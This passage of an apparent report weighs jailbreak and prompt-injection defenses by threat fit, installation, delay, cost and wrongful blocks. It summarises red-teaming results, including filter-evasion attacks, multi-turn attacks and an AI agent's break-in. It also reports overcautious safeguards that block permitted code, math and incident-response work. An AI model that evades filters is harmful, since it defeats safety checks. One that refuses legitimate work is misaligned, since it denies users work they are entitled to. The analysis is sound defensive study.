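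An application builder such as a bank has little reason to build its own biological weapons filter, especially if its model supplier already has one. It can instead block requests outside the product's purpose. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter in production for AI agents, evaluates it on such out-of-domain requests as well as on malicious users.

### The 2024 attempt to block one subject

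Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tested whether jailbreak defense becomes solvable when the task is narrower. They tried to stop models from helping anyone make a bomb while leaving all other abilities intact. The models are now long out of date, but the method is still instructive.

The researchers counted an answer as harmful only if it added technical detail well beyond Wikipedia's basic description and would enable a middle-school student to build a lethal device. People graded the answers, because a team could have used an automated grader as its filter and guaranteed itself a perfect score. The attackers could read the instructions given to the model and the filter but had no access to the weights. Attackers usually know less than this about a closed product, so a defense that withstood these attacks would probably have held up in practice.

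A fixed set of 321 existing jailbreaks failed completely against the Claude 3 and GPT-4 models and succeeded in 4% to 7% of cases against two versions of GPT-3.5. But one hand-written request, adapted slightly to each model, got harmful answers from every model in at least 20% of tries. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 known attacks, the three resulting models resisted the fixed set but still gave harmful answers in 10% to 60% of tries with the hand-written request.

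For filters with an adjustable threshold, the researchers measured the share of ordinary requests a filter would have to refuse to catch every successful jailbreak. They considered a filter broken if that share was above 5%. All five existing filters passed on the fixed set, but all five failed when the attacker made the model produce text meant to mislead the filter. Each would then have had to refuse at least 30% of ordinary requests. The filter built on GPT-4o, the strongest model, did worst at 100%, although it had done well against the hand-written request.

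The researchers' own filter read the whole exchange and worked through a checklist. Volunteers made more than 3,000 attempts to beat it, and six worked. The team used those six to improve the filter, which then missed one of the 321 old jailbreaks. Because the filter had no adjustable threshold, the only way to catch that one was to refuse everything, so it too scored 100%.

That standard is harsh for a filter with one miss in 321, and a company might gladly accept such a filter for everyday abuse. The standard makes more sense for a catastrophic subject, because attackers can share and reuse a single jailbreak that works consistently. The study shows that a narrow subject doesn't by itself make a filter reliable, but it doesn't show that narrow filters are useless. Three of the ten researchers worked at Anthropic, which introduced its own narrow filters, Constitutional Classifiers, the following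 year.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues left perplexity filters and randomized smoothing, the technique behind SmoothLLM, out of their study because the papers that introduced them had already reported weakness against natural-language attacks or too much damage to performance.

### What installation requires

Even a defense that fits the threat is useless to a team that can't install it. The table shows what three kinds of adopters can do.

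| The defense needs | Examples | Model developer | Builder running an open-weight model | Builder renting a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the weights | Circuit Breakers, SecAlign | Yes | Yes, with the skill and machines for training | No, apart from any fine-tuning the provider sells |
| The model's activations | Activation probes | Yes | Yes, if the serving software exposes them | No |
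| Control of how the model generates text | Defenses that steer or interrupt an answer | Yes | Yes, with changes to the serving software | Only by holding back finished text |
| A second model that reads text | Llama Guard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra text or markings in the prompt | Self-reminders, Spotlighting | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A cloud provider can do almost anything with an open-weight model, but it would presumably need the owner's consent to change the weights or read the activations of another company's closed model.

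The top row of the table rules out a large share of published defenses for many adopters. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) find in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* that defenses based on retraining are among the most common. Retraining adds little computation when the model answers a request, but someone has to repeat it for every model. This is a burden even for a company that owns its weights if it offers several models or replaces them often.

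Probes have a similar limitation. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that a probe is tied to one model and can't run until that model has started to process the prompt, so it can't serve as a common gateway to models behind different APIs. Filters that read text can do this, because most of them use no information about the model they protect and can run as a separate service, as *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) notes in its comparison of filters. IBM has run such a filter system internally since late 2023. The system, described in *OneShield* (2025), checks traffic to both IBM's own models and outside ones, typically thousands of requests a day.

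Some products also need a defense that can handle long conversations and long inputs. Cisco tested 15 closed models and found attack success rates of 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts but 7.9% to 88.3% for attacks over several turns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn attacks* (2026). The ranking of the models also changed, so a single-prompt test may favor the wrong one. A filter that receives only the latest message can't detect an attack that builds gradually over several messages. Long inputs also cause problems for both probes and filters that read text. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as a filter, scored 0.925 out of 1 on one set of attacks and 0.432 on a set labeled "Long".

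A text filter doesn't check the images a product accepts, and Microsoft's red team found that rudimentary tricks work on many models that read images. Tools create another gap. In two of the sessions that Cisco Talos recovered, an assistant carried out more than 4,200 tool actions on a few instructions from its user, so a filter on the user's messages would have covered very little of the activity. *Persona Guardrail* acknowledges that its results don't establish protection against attacks over several turns, planted instructions or unauthorized tool actions in intermediate steps.

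The attackers in the Talos cases worked in languages including French, Turkish, Spanish, Chinese and Portuguese. A filter that its makers tested only in English might do well or badly on those prompts, so the team would have to test it in those languages itself.

### A travel insurer rents a model

Suppose a travel insurer rents a closed model through an API. Its chatbot answers customers in six languages, looks at photos of damaged luggage and files claims.

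The team first considers Circuit Breakers, which requires retraining with access to the model's internal states, and the insurer doesn't have that access. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on example conversations, as Wang, Hughes and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. The insurer could teach refusals that way, but it couldn't reproduce Circuit Breakers, and it would have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever the provider retired the model. Switching to an open-weight model would give the insurer the access it needs, but it would then have to run and maintain the model itself just to use one defense.

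The team then considers a filter that needs only text. The insurer's application sends each customer message to the filter, forwards it to the model if it passes, and has the filter check the answer before the customer sees it. The model's provider doesn't have to do anything, and the insurer can keep the filter if it changes models.

The team can therefore install the filter, but an off-the-shelf version with categories for weapons and hate speech may not fit the threat. The insurer's likelier problems are customers who want help inventing a claim and people who use the chatbot as a free general assistant. The team needs rules for both, and tests in all six languages. It should send the filter the whole conversation rather than just the last message. If a user says they are a claims manager, the application should check their login, since the filter cannot verify this.

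The filter still doesn't cover the photos or the claims system. The insurer could require an employee to approve large payments, which would limit the damage even if a jailbreak succeeded. If the insurer still wants the protection that retraining offers, it has to choose a provider that has already retrained its model.

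## Counting the added delay and computing cost

The travel insurer can install a filter that reads text, but its customers then have to wait while the filter runs, and the insurer has to pay for the computing. The delay and the cost vary widely between designs. A small classifier adds a few hundredths of a second, while a defense that answers every question ten times makes the model bill ten times as large.

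### What the user waits for

Users notice two kinds of delay in a chatbot. Time to first token is the wait between sending a message and seeing the first word. Inter-token latency is the gap between one token and the next, which determines how smoothly the text flows. If the first token takes f seconds and each later one takes t seconds, an answer of n tokens is complete after

f + (n − 1) × t seconds.

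If the first token takes half a second and each later one takes 0.02 seconds, a 300-token answer takes about 6.5 seconds. The user starts reading after half a second, though, and may hardly notice the rest of the wait.

Engineers usually set latency targets for nearly all requests rather than for the average, because an average can hide a minority of very slow ones. In a talk reported by InfoQ (2026), the example target for an online shop's chatbot was a first token within 200 milliseconds and at most 50 milliseconds between tokens, for 99% of requests. The other 1% may take longer, which amounts to 1,000 requests a day if the chatbot handles 100,000.

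Every extra model call makes a slow response more likely. Suppose each call has a 1% chance of being slow, independently of the others. A request that needs two calls then has about a 2% chance of including a slow one. If the defense requires waiting for ten calls, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

### Checks before, alongside and after the answer

If a check takes c seconds and the model takes f seconds to produce its first word, running the check before the model starts delays that word to c + f seconds. If both start together, the first word can appear as soon as the slower of the two is ready, so a check that takes less than f seconds adds no delay. However, the company then pays to generate the beginnings of answers that the check blocks.

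Checking the finished answer conflicts with streaming, the practice of showing text as the model writes it. If the check takes 0.3 seconds, the 300-token answer above is complete only slightly later, after 6.8 seconds instead of 6.5, but the user waits 6.8 seconds to see any text, instead of half a second.

A filter can check the answer in pieces, and the system holds back each piece until the filter has checked it. Each check may have to reread the prompt and all the earlier pieces, which costs money.

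Wang and colleagues tested the same filters on prompts and on answers, and each filter added more delay when it checked answers. Some prompt filters even shortened the total response time for attacks, because a blocked prompt never reaches the model. Ordinary users don't get faster responses, because their prompts still go to the model.

### Extra calls in the published designs

SmoothLLM calls the model once for each altered copy of a prompt, so ten copies take ten calls, while an undefended chatbot makes one. According to *SmoothLLM* (2023), the defense typically uses no more than 20 copies. Two copies cut the success rate of GCG attacks on Llama 2 from 52% to 3.1%, and more than six cut it to below 1%. A variant that does less damage to normal answers also runs the model on the original prompt, which adds one call.

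The SmoothLLM paper defends the extra queries by comparing them with the attacker's, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix. That comparison is not much help to a company, because the attacker can reuse a suffix after producing it once, while the company must run extra queries for every request, including honest ones. With ten copies of each prompt and 100,000 requests a day, SmoothLLM makes 900,000 extra calls daily and passes the attacker's 256,000 in about seven hours.

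MELON runs the agent a second time at each step, with the user's task masked. If both runs are about to make similar tool calls, planted text probably prompted the call, so the system stops the agent. According to *MELON* (2025), this about doubles API costs. The added delay should be much smaller, because the two runs can go in parallel and share some computation. Most of that delay comes from a separate service that measures how similar the tool calls are.

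Using a model as a judge adds at least one model call, and some designs need several. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses four. The first turns the prompt into a structured summary, and the second rebuilds the prompt from that summary alone. The third compares the rebuilt prompt with the original, on the theory that a disguised request will lose important details in the process. The fourth judges directly whether the prompt asks for something harmful. The first three must run in sequence because each needs the previous one's output.

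Small text classifiers need much less computation than large guard models. Meta's first Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, or weights, while the original Llama Guard has about seven billion. Prompt Guard also classifies its input without generating any text. Activation probes need even less computation.

### The insurer's bill

These counts become delays and dollars only with a particular workload. The following figures for the insurer's chatbot are all assumptions, mostly chosen to be round:

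- The chatbot receives 100,000 requests a day. For each one, the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300.
- The first token takes 0.5 seconds and each later one 0.02 seconds.
- The model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.
- The judge is a smaller model at a tenth of those prices. It reads 500 extra tokens of instructions, writes 10 tokens and takes 0.3 seconds.
- The small classifier takes 0.02 seconds, including the network, on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) that costs $2 an hour.
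- Each of DoubtProbe's four calls goes to the main model, reads 1,500 tokens and writes 100.
- The servers have enough spare capacity that parallel calls don't slow one another down.

The delays for the classifier and the judge are loosely based on a February 2026 table on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. The table lists 4 milliseconds for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and 317 milliseconds for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano.

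| Design | Calls to large models | First word | Full answer | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1 | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | $250 |
| Small classifier on the prompt | 1 | 0.52 s | 6.52 s | $250 to $298 |
| Judge on the prompt, before the model starts | 2 | 0.8 s | 6.8 s | $266 |
| Judge on the prompt, alongside the model | 2 | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | $266 |
| Judge on the finished answer | 2 | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | $269 |
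| Judge on every 50 tokens of the answer | 7 | 1.8 s | 6.8 s | $354 |
| DoubtProbe | 5 | 7.5 s | 7.5 s | $1,050 |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies at once | 10 | 6.5 s | 6.5 s | $2,500 |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies in turn | 10 | 65 s | 65 s | $2,500 |

The classifier's cost is a range because it depends on whether the insurer has its own GPU or shares one. At 4 milliseconds each, 100,000 checks take less than seven minutes a day, so a dedicated GPU would be idle most of the time. It would cost $48 a day, while a share of one would cost about 22 cents.

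Checking the answer every 50 tokens brings the wait for the first word back to under two seconds, but it takes more than five times as much computation as checking once at the end, because the judge reads the prompt and its own instructions six times. Storing the computation from earlier readings could avoid much of this repeated work.

DoubtProbe makes the full answer 15% slower and the first word fifteen times slower. A paper that reported only the total time would make the delay look small. Sending DoubtProbe's calls to a cheaper model would lower the bill but might reduce accuracy.

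MELON isn't in the table because it checks tool calls rather than answers. If the insurer's chatbot uses tools in 10% of requests, for instance to file a claim, and these requests cost the same as ordinary ones, MELON's second run adds $25 a day. That might be a reasonable price for protecting a system that pays out money. The cost of running a coding agent would nearly double, because it uses tools for almost everything.

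### The guardrail study's measurements

Wang and colleagues measured the delay and memory use added by thirteen configurations of nine guardrails, most of them filters, on Nvidia H800 GPUs. The protected models were small, with 8 and 13 billion parameters. Delay was the average increase in total response time on harmless prompts, and memory use was the increase in peak GPU memory.

Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, a perplexity filter and SelfDefend added negligible delay. SelfDefend uses a second model to examine the request while the first one answers. Most of the other defenses added at most about half a second. The slowest were GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and GradientCuff, which analyzes gradients. GuardReasoner's prompt check is the slowest according to the study's text, but its answer check ranks last in the study's scores.

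The defenses ranked differently on memory. Prompt Guard, GradientCuff and SmoothLLM needed almost none. SmoothLLM has high overhead in other ways, but it doesn't load a model of its own. The perplexity filter is crude, but it used a seven-billion-parameter model, and its memory score was about the same as SelfDefend's. GuardReasoner used the most memory.

The researchers then averaged scores for attack success rate by attempt, the share of attacks that passed the guardrail, delay, memory and false positive rate. Prompt Guard ranked first, followed by Llama Guard used to check answers and the version of SelfDefend that looks for the user's intent.

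The average weights all five scores equally, and the ranking depends heavily on that choice. Under a stricter definition, a design counts as a best trade-off if no other design beats it on every measure. Twelve of the thirteen designs qualify. Only GradSafe doesn't, because Prompt Guard beats it on all five. Leaving delay and memory out of the average moves GuardReasoner's answer check from eleventh place to first and drops Prompt Guard to the middle. A researcher who looks only at security and false positives would therefore choose one of the slowest and most memory-intensive designs in the study.

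These results are more useful for ranking the designs than for predicting what the insurer's customers would experience. They are averages of total response time, so they don't show how long the slowest 1% of requests take or how soon the first word appears.

### How papers report delay

Wang and colleagues write that evaluations frequently overlook delay, memory use and false positives, but nobody appears to have counted how many defense papers report delay. Papers that discuss overhead use different measures. *SmoothLLM* mainly counts queries, while the overhead analysis in *MELON* identifies where delay would come from without giving a figure in seconds.

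Yin and colleagues timed their defense, DoubtProbe, and eleven others. They report that DoubtProbe made responses 5% slower, while SmoothLLM added thirteen times the undefended model's response time. In DoubtProbe's published procedure, the system starts writing the answer immediately but shows it only when both the answer and the verdict are complete. The 5% is therefore an increase in total time, and a user expecting streamed text would wait much longer for the first word. The figure also excludes the computing cost of four extra calls to a 72-billion-parameter model.

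The timing test also used only five harmless and five harmful prompts, each measured three times, which is far too few to find the slowest 1% of requests. Self-reminders were 22% slower than no defense in this test. Reading a few extra sentences can't plausibly take that long, so the difference probably comes from longer answers or random variation. If it was random variation, the error in DoubtProbe's 5% figure could easily be more than 5 percentage points.

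The measured delay also depends on how a defense is implemented. The researchers ran most of the defenses on their own server but reached the Llama Guard models through an outside API, and these were 33% to 50% slower than no defense. Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard on their own GPUs and found almost no delay. The two studies' results also differ for SmoothLLM, which added only a moderate delay in the earlier study. Running SmoothLLM's copies of the prompt in parallel rather than one after another could explain much of the gap, as the insurer's example shows.

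### Measurements of commercial filters

Published figures for commercial filters also vary widely. *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* comes from a security vendor, GuardionAI, and ranks the company's own filter first. The table compares the delays in that benchmark with those on Wizwand, in milliseconds.

| Filter | Wizwand | GuardionAI, median | GuardionAI, 90th percentile |
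|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Prompt Shield | 77 | 169 | 204 |
| Google's Model Armor | 81 | 381 | 1,549 |
| Amazon's guardrails | 235 | 445 | 892 |

GuardionAI's medians are roughly two to five times the Wizwand figures. Distance from the provider's servers, longer prompts or a busier service could all contribute to the difference. The Wizwand table lists an Nvidia A100 GPU as the hardware for every entry, which is almost certainly wrong for services that run on the provider's own machines.

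GuardionAI has a commercial reason to make its competitors look slow, but its 90th-percentile response times illustrate a real problem. It reports that one request in ten to Model Armor takes more than 1.5 seconds. The insurer could find out how much delay each filter would add to its own product by sending each one a few thousand typical messages from its own servers and looking at the slowest responses.

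In October 2026, Red Hat published *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026), which compares its own guardrails with Jev, a new kind of model from TypeSafe, on safety, cost and delay. Karo and ToxSec (2026), in *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security*, explain that Jev returns a decision with a probability instead of free-form text. They consider it fast and cheap enough to check every action an agent takes, but warn that it can be confidently wrong and shouldn't be what grants permission. Red Hat's comparison measures the right three things together, but the company supplies one of the products, so a buyer would want to repeat the test before relying on it.

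### The missing delay budget

No company is known to have published a delay budget for a jailbreak filter, though product teams are often said to have a fixed one for safety checks. The targets that InfoQ reports are examples from a talk and cover the whole system, with no part reserved for a filter. But they show how tight a budget could be. The insurer's 300-millisecond judge alone would exceed a 200-millisecond limit for the first token.

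Data443, which sells a gateway that checks AI traffic, promises to add less than 50 milliseconds to 99% of the requests it lets through. It calls this delay insignificant because the slowest 1% of long answers from leading models take 8 to 15 seconds. The delay is small compared with that total time, but 50 milliseconds would use up a quarter of a 200-millisecond target for the first token.

Companies' practices are somewhat better evidence. OpenAI tolerates noticeable pauses in some of GPT-5.6's answers, though it hasn't said how many answers are affected or how long the pauses last. The acceptable delay also depends on the product. The same talk suggested that an application that answers from a collection of documents needs accuracy and completeness more than speed.

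### Cheaper models and slower answers

Falling prices could make these costs less important. If every price in the insurer's example dropped by 90%, SmoothLLM with ten copies would cost $250 a day, the same as the undefended chatbot costs now. A company that was content with the old bill could afford it. But the undefended chatbot would then cost $25 a day, so SmoothLLM would still be ten times as expensive. The insurer could spend the $225 difference on a better model or longer answers, or save it.

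Prices don't all fall together, which favors defenses with a separate checker. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) lists five recent products that promise fast, inexpensive classification, including Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API. If checker prices fall while the main model's price stays the same, adding a checker becomes almost free. SmoothLLM and MELON would not become cheaper, because their extra calls go to the main model.

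Slow reasoning models change the delay more than the cost. If the insurer switches to a model that writes 1,000 hidden tokens of reasoning before each answer, and the other assumptions stay the same, the first visible word appears after 20.5 seconds. DoubtProbe takes only 7.5 seconds, so it adds no noticeable delay if the system runs it during the reasoning and streams the answer once the verdict is in. The bill without a defense rises to $750 a day, and DoubtProbe adds $800, which roughly doubles the bill instead of quadrupling it. The argument therefore largely holds for checks on the prompt.

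Checks on the finished answer don't benefit in the same way. The judge still delays the first word by 6.3 seconds, because the user has to wait for the whole visible answer. That may be less annoying after a 20-second wait, but a company that streams its answers would still notice the difference. SmoothLLM does worst because it also repeats the hidden reasoning, which raises its bill from $2,500 to $7,500.

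Small delays can also add up when an agent takes many actions. In the two Cisco Talos sessions with more than 4,200 tool actions, a judge that took 0.3 seconds to approve each action before it ran would have added 21 minutes in total. A classifier that took 0.02 seconds per action would have added less than a minute and a half.

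## Counting the legitimate requests a defense would block

A filter can slow responses slightly for every user, and it also denies an answer to anyone whose honest question it mistakes for an attack. Because nearly all of a chatbot's users are honest, even a small error rate can produce far more wrongful blocks than stopped attacks.

### Ten million conversations a day

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, one in 100,000 of them is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. The share of harmful conversations is the least certain of these assumptions, since a company can't count the attacks it fails to notice. On these numbers, the chatbot has 100 harmful conversations a day and the filter stops 95. The number of legitimate conversations it also stops depends on its false positive rate.

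| False positive rate | Legitimate conversations blocked per day | Harmful conversations caught | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | 95 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.05% | About 5,000 | 95 | About 1 in 54 |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 95 | About half |

The last column follows from a short formula. If r is the share of conversations that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false positive rate, then

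share of blocks that are correct = r × c / (r × c + (1 − r) × f).

The 0.05% row is realistic for a very good filter, since it is about the flag rate Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's newer classifiers. The 5% limit that Wang, Hughes and colleagues set in their bomb-making study would allow 500,000 wrongful blocks a day on this chatbot.

Test sets hide the problem because they usually contain a much higher share of attacks than live traffic does. If a researcher tests the 1% filter on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, it blocks 950 attacks and 10 harmless prompts, so 99% of its blocks are correct. In the live chatbot, only about 0.1% of the same filter's blocks are correct.

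The result also depends on how common the abuse is. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the 1% filter would catch 9,500 a day, and about 9% of its blocks would be correct. A filter for common misuse can therefore tolerate a higher error rate than one that looks for people trying to build bombs.

Wrongful blocks also create work for the company. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each block, the 1% filter would need more than a thousand full-time reviewers and the 0.05% filter about 53.

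### Several filters and many requests

Adding filters increases the number of legitimate requests blocked. If five filters each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). For a service with 10 million legitimate conversations a day, that is 490,000 blocked. Filters trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower the total, but they probably also miss the same attacks, so the extra filters add less protection.

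A cascade reduces the number of legitimate requests blocked, because it blocks a request only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags 5% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the cascade blocks 0.05%. The catch rates multiply as well, so to catch 95% of attacks overall, the stages would have to catch about 98% and 97%.

Heavy users run into errors more often. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, someone who sends 20 of them a day has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block that day. An agent that goes through 200 checks in one job has an 87% chance of at least one. With an error rate of 0.05%, the agent's chance falls to about 10%.

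Some users are wrongly blocked much more often than others, though these figures were calculated as if errors were random. A filter for biological weapons will almost never block someone writing a wedding speech, but it may block the biology student from earlier several times in an afternoon. A product can therefore have a low average error rate and still barely work for one profession.

### Choosing the threshold

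Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. The numbers below, for one filter on the chatbot above, are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations caught, of 100 | Legitimate conversations blocked | Extra wrongful blocks for each extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 1,000 | |
| 0.7 | 80 | 5,000 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
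| 0.3 | 95 | 100,000 | 14,000 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 500,000 | 100,000 |

Catching each additional attack means blocking more legitimate requests than the last one did, because the remaining attacks look increasingly like ordinary requests. A company choosing between two thresholds should look at the last column rather than at the average number of legitimate requests blocked per attack caught.

The table also shows why nobody can compare detection rates without knowing the thresholds behind them. If one paper reports catching 95% of attacks and another reports 80%, both figures could come from this filter at different thresholds. A fair comparison sets each filter's threshold so that all of them wrongly block the same share of the same legitimate requests, say 0.1%, and then counts the attacks each one catches. Better still, a paper can publish the whole curve of detection rate against the share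 of legitimate requests blocked, so that a product team can look up the result at the error rate it will accept.

### Two comparisons of commercial filters

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* compares the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. Before March 10, 2025, the team sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked in earlier tests. It used the same language model on every platform and set every filter to its strictest level.

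| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked at input, of 1,000 | Jailbreaks blocked at input, of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (92%) |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but wrongly blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Nobody would choose it at that setting. It might match Platform 2 at a looser setting, but Unit 42 did not report results for one. Platform 1 already ran at its strictest setting, so its customers can't catch more jailbreaks by accepting more wrongful blocks.

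Most of the wrongly blocked prompts were about math or code. Of Platform 3's 131 mistakes, 95 were math questions and 25 were requests to review harmless code. All seven mistakes on the other two platforms were also code review requests. These errors would hardly matter to the travel insurer, whose customers don't ask about algebra, but they would make the filter unusable for a homework tutor. The filters on the models' answers blocked only two harmless responses. They also blocked very few harmful ones, partly because the models often refused, so there was no harmful answer to block.

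A thousand prompts is too few to measure the rates a large product needs. If a filter wrongly blocks one of 1,000 legitimate prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. On the chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, that means between 250 and 56,000 wrongful blocks daily. To show with the same confidence that a filter's rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 legitimate requests with none wrongly blocked.

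*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* is broader but harder to interpret. Researchers at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells filters, tested 22 configurations. Ten were dedicated filters, including their own, and the other twelve were four general language models, each acting as a filter under three different instructions. They used five sets of attacks and five sets of harmless prompts. One harmless set, PHTest, consists of prompts that only look harmful, the way a question about how to kill a frozen computer process might.

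The study reports F1 scores instead of false positive rates. F1 combines two quantities: precision, the share of blocks (or passes) that are correct, and recall, the share of the relevant cases that the filter finds. On a set that contains only legitimate requests, the two can be converted. A score of F corresponds to a false positive rate of

2 × (1 − F) / (2 − F).

Amazon's Bedrock filter scored 0.112 on a popular collection of ChatGPT prompts, which means it blocked about 94% of them if none were harmful. Many of these prompts tell the model to act as an expert or character, which is also a common jailbreak technique. On a set of ordinary questions from chatbot users, the filter scored 0.950, which means it wrongly blocked about 10%, again assuming none were harmful.

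Microsoft's Azure filter is at the other extreme. It had a perfect score on three of the five harmless sets, including PHTest, but scored 0.010 on one of the attack sets, so it let nearly all of those attacks through. A filter that passes everything never blocks a legitimate request, so a false positive rate means little without the catch rate.

The study's clearest trade-off came from changing one model's instructions. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked only for a verdict, it scored 0.963 on PHTest and 0.778 on WildJailbreak, a set of attacks. When it had to reason step by step first, its score on the attacks rose to 0.895, but its PHTest score fell to 0.821. By the formula above, the share of PHTest requests it wrongly blocked rose from about 7% to about 30%.

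The researchers conclude that no filter can reduce missed attacks without blocking more legitimate content or losing usefulness. Their data supports this better for different settings of one filter than for a choice between filters. Some filters are better than others, so a buyer can reduce both missed attacks and blocked legitimate content by switching. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash with the simple instructions did at least as well as OpenAI's moderation service on all ten sets, though it took about twice as long on the harmless ones.

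### Tasks that agents no longer finish

A single wrongful block can ruin an agent's whole task. In their study of twelve defenses, Nasr and colleagues measured this effect for some of them by counting how many of AgentDojo's ordinary office tasks an agent completed with the defense in place. The table gives the percentage completed for those defenses and for three of the underlying models.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
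|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 57% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 76% | 39% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 75% | 54% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 77% | 58% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 61% | 51% |
| MELON | 58% | 66% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 54% | 31% |
| Protect AI's detector | 39% | 42% | 29% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard each prevented the agent from completing almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Both filters scan the material the agent reads for prompt injection. If a filter misclassifies an ordinary email as an attack and removes it, the agent may lack information it needs. Even small error rates can cause a loss this large. If a task required five checks, a filter that wrongly blocked 12% of harmless passages would produce the drop in task completion from 74% to 39%.

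Prompt Guard barely reduced utility, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks only from 30% to 26%. PIGuard stopped all of those attacks and resisted adaptive attacks somewhat better than the other filters did. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would stay even this robust if it were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, block no requests and mostly preserved utility. However, Spotlighting reduced Llama's utility score from 57% to 39%, probably because that model handled the added markings poorly. A product team therefore has to measure utility with the model it uses.

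AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, so each counts for about one percentage point. GPT-5 Mini completed five more tasks with Prompt Guard than without it. A filter has no obvious way to make an agent more capable, so differences of this size are probably noise, but the drops of 30 points or more are not.

### An incident responder looks like an attacker

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines and finished in hours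 work that would usually take days.

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco Talos, uses the incident to argue that safeguards hinder defenders while attackers avoid them. An attacker can choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse, but a security team that depends on a cloud model has to work by hand during an emergency if the model refuses. Bianco advises teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready.

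Bianco also writes that the change of model delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face mentions the blocks in its account, but not a delay. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, and Hugging Face adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But the company was unusually well placed to recover, because its business is running open-weight models.

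Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because a criminal could have submitted the same material.

Blocking legitimate requests can also lead users to move their work to other models. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are leading security vendors to combine several models and to host open-weight ones themselves. Once a vendor moves work to another model, the original provider can no longer monitor that work for misuse.

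### Verification programs

OpenAI and Anthropic both verify security workers and loosen the filters for them. OpenAI planned to extend its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. A smaller group with stronger verification got GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose training made it more permissive but not much more capable. In OpenAI's example, the default model declined to build a demonstration of a published software flaw. The version for verified defenders built it but declined to try it on a live system,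 and GPT-5.5-Cyber did both.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also has three levels, as of October 2026.

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorized tests of power grids and similar systems | Organizations | None |

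An individual may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. Organizations must confirm security measures, and a security firm needs separate approval before it uses the program for clients. Most participants must also let Anthropic retain their data. Free-plan users can't join, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked.

These programs help people who know in advance that they will need them. Two days is a reasonable wait for a security team setting up its tools, but too long for a company that has just discovered a break-in. The programs also don't help programmers whose ordinary code happens to resemble an exploit, because they have no reason to apply as security professionals.

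### What a wrongful block costs the user

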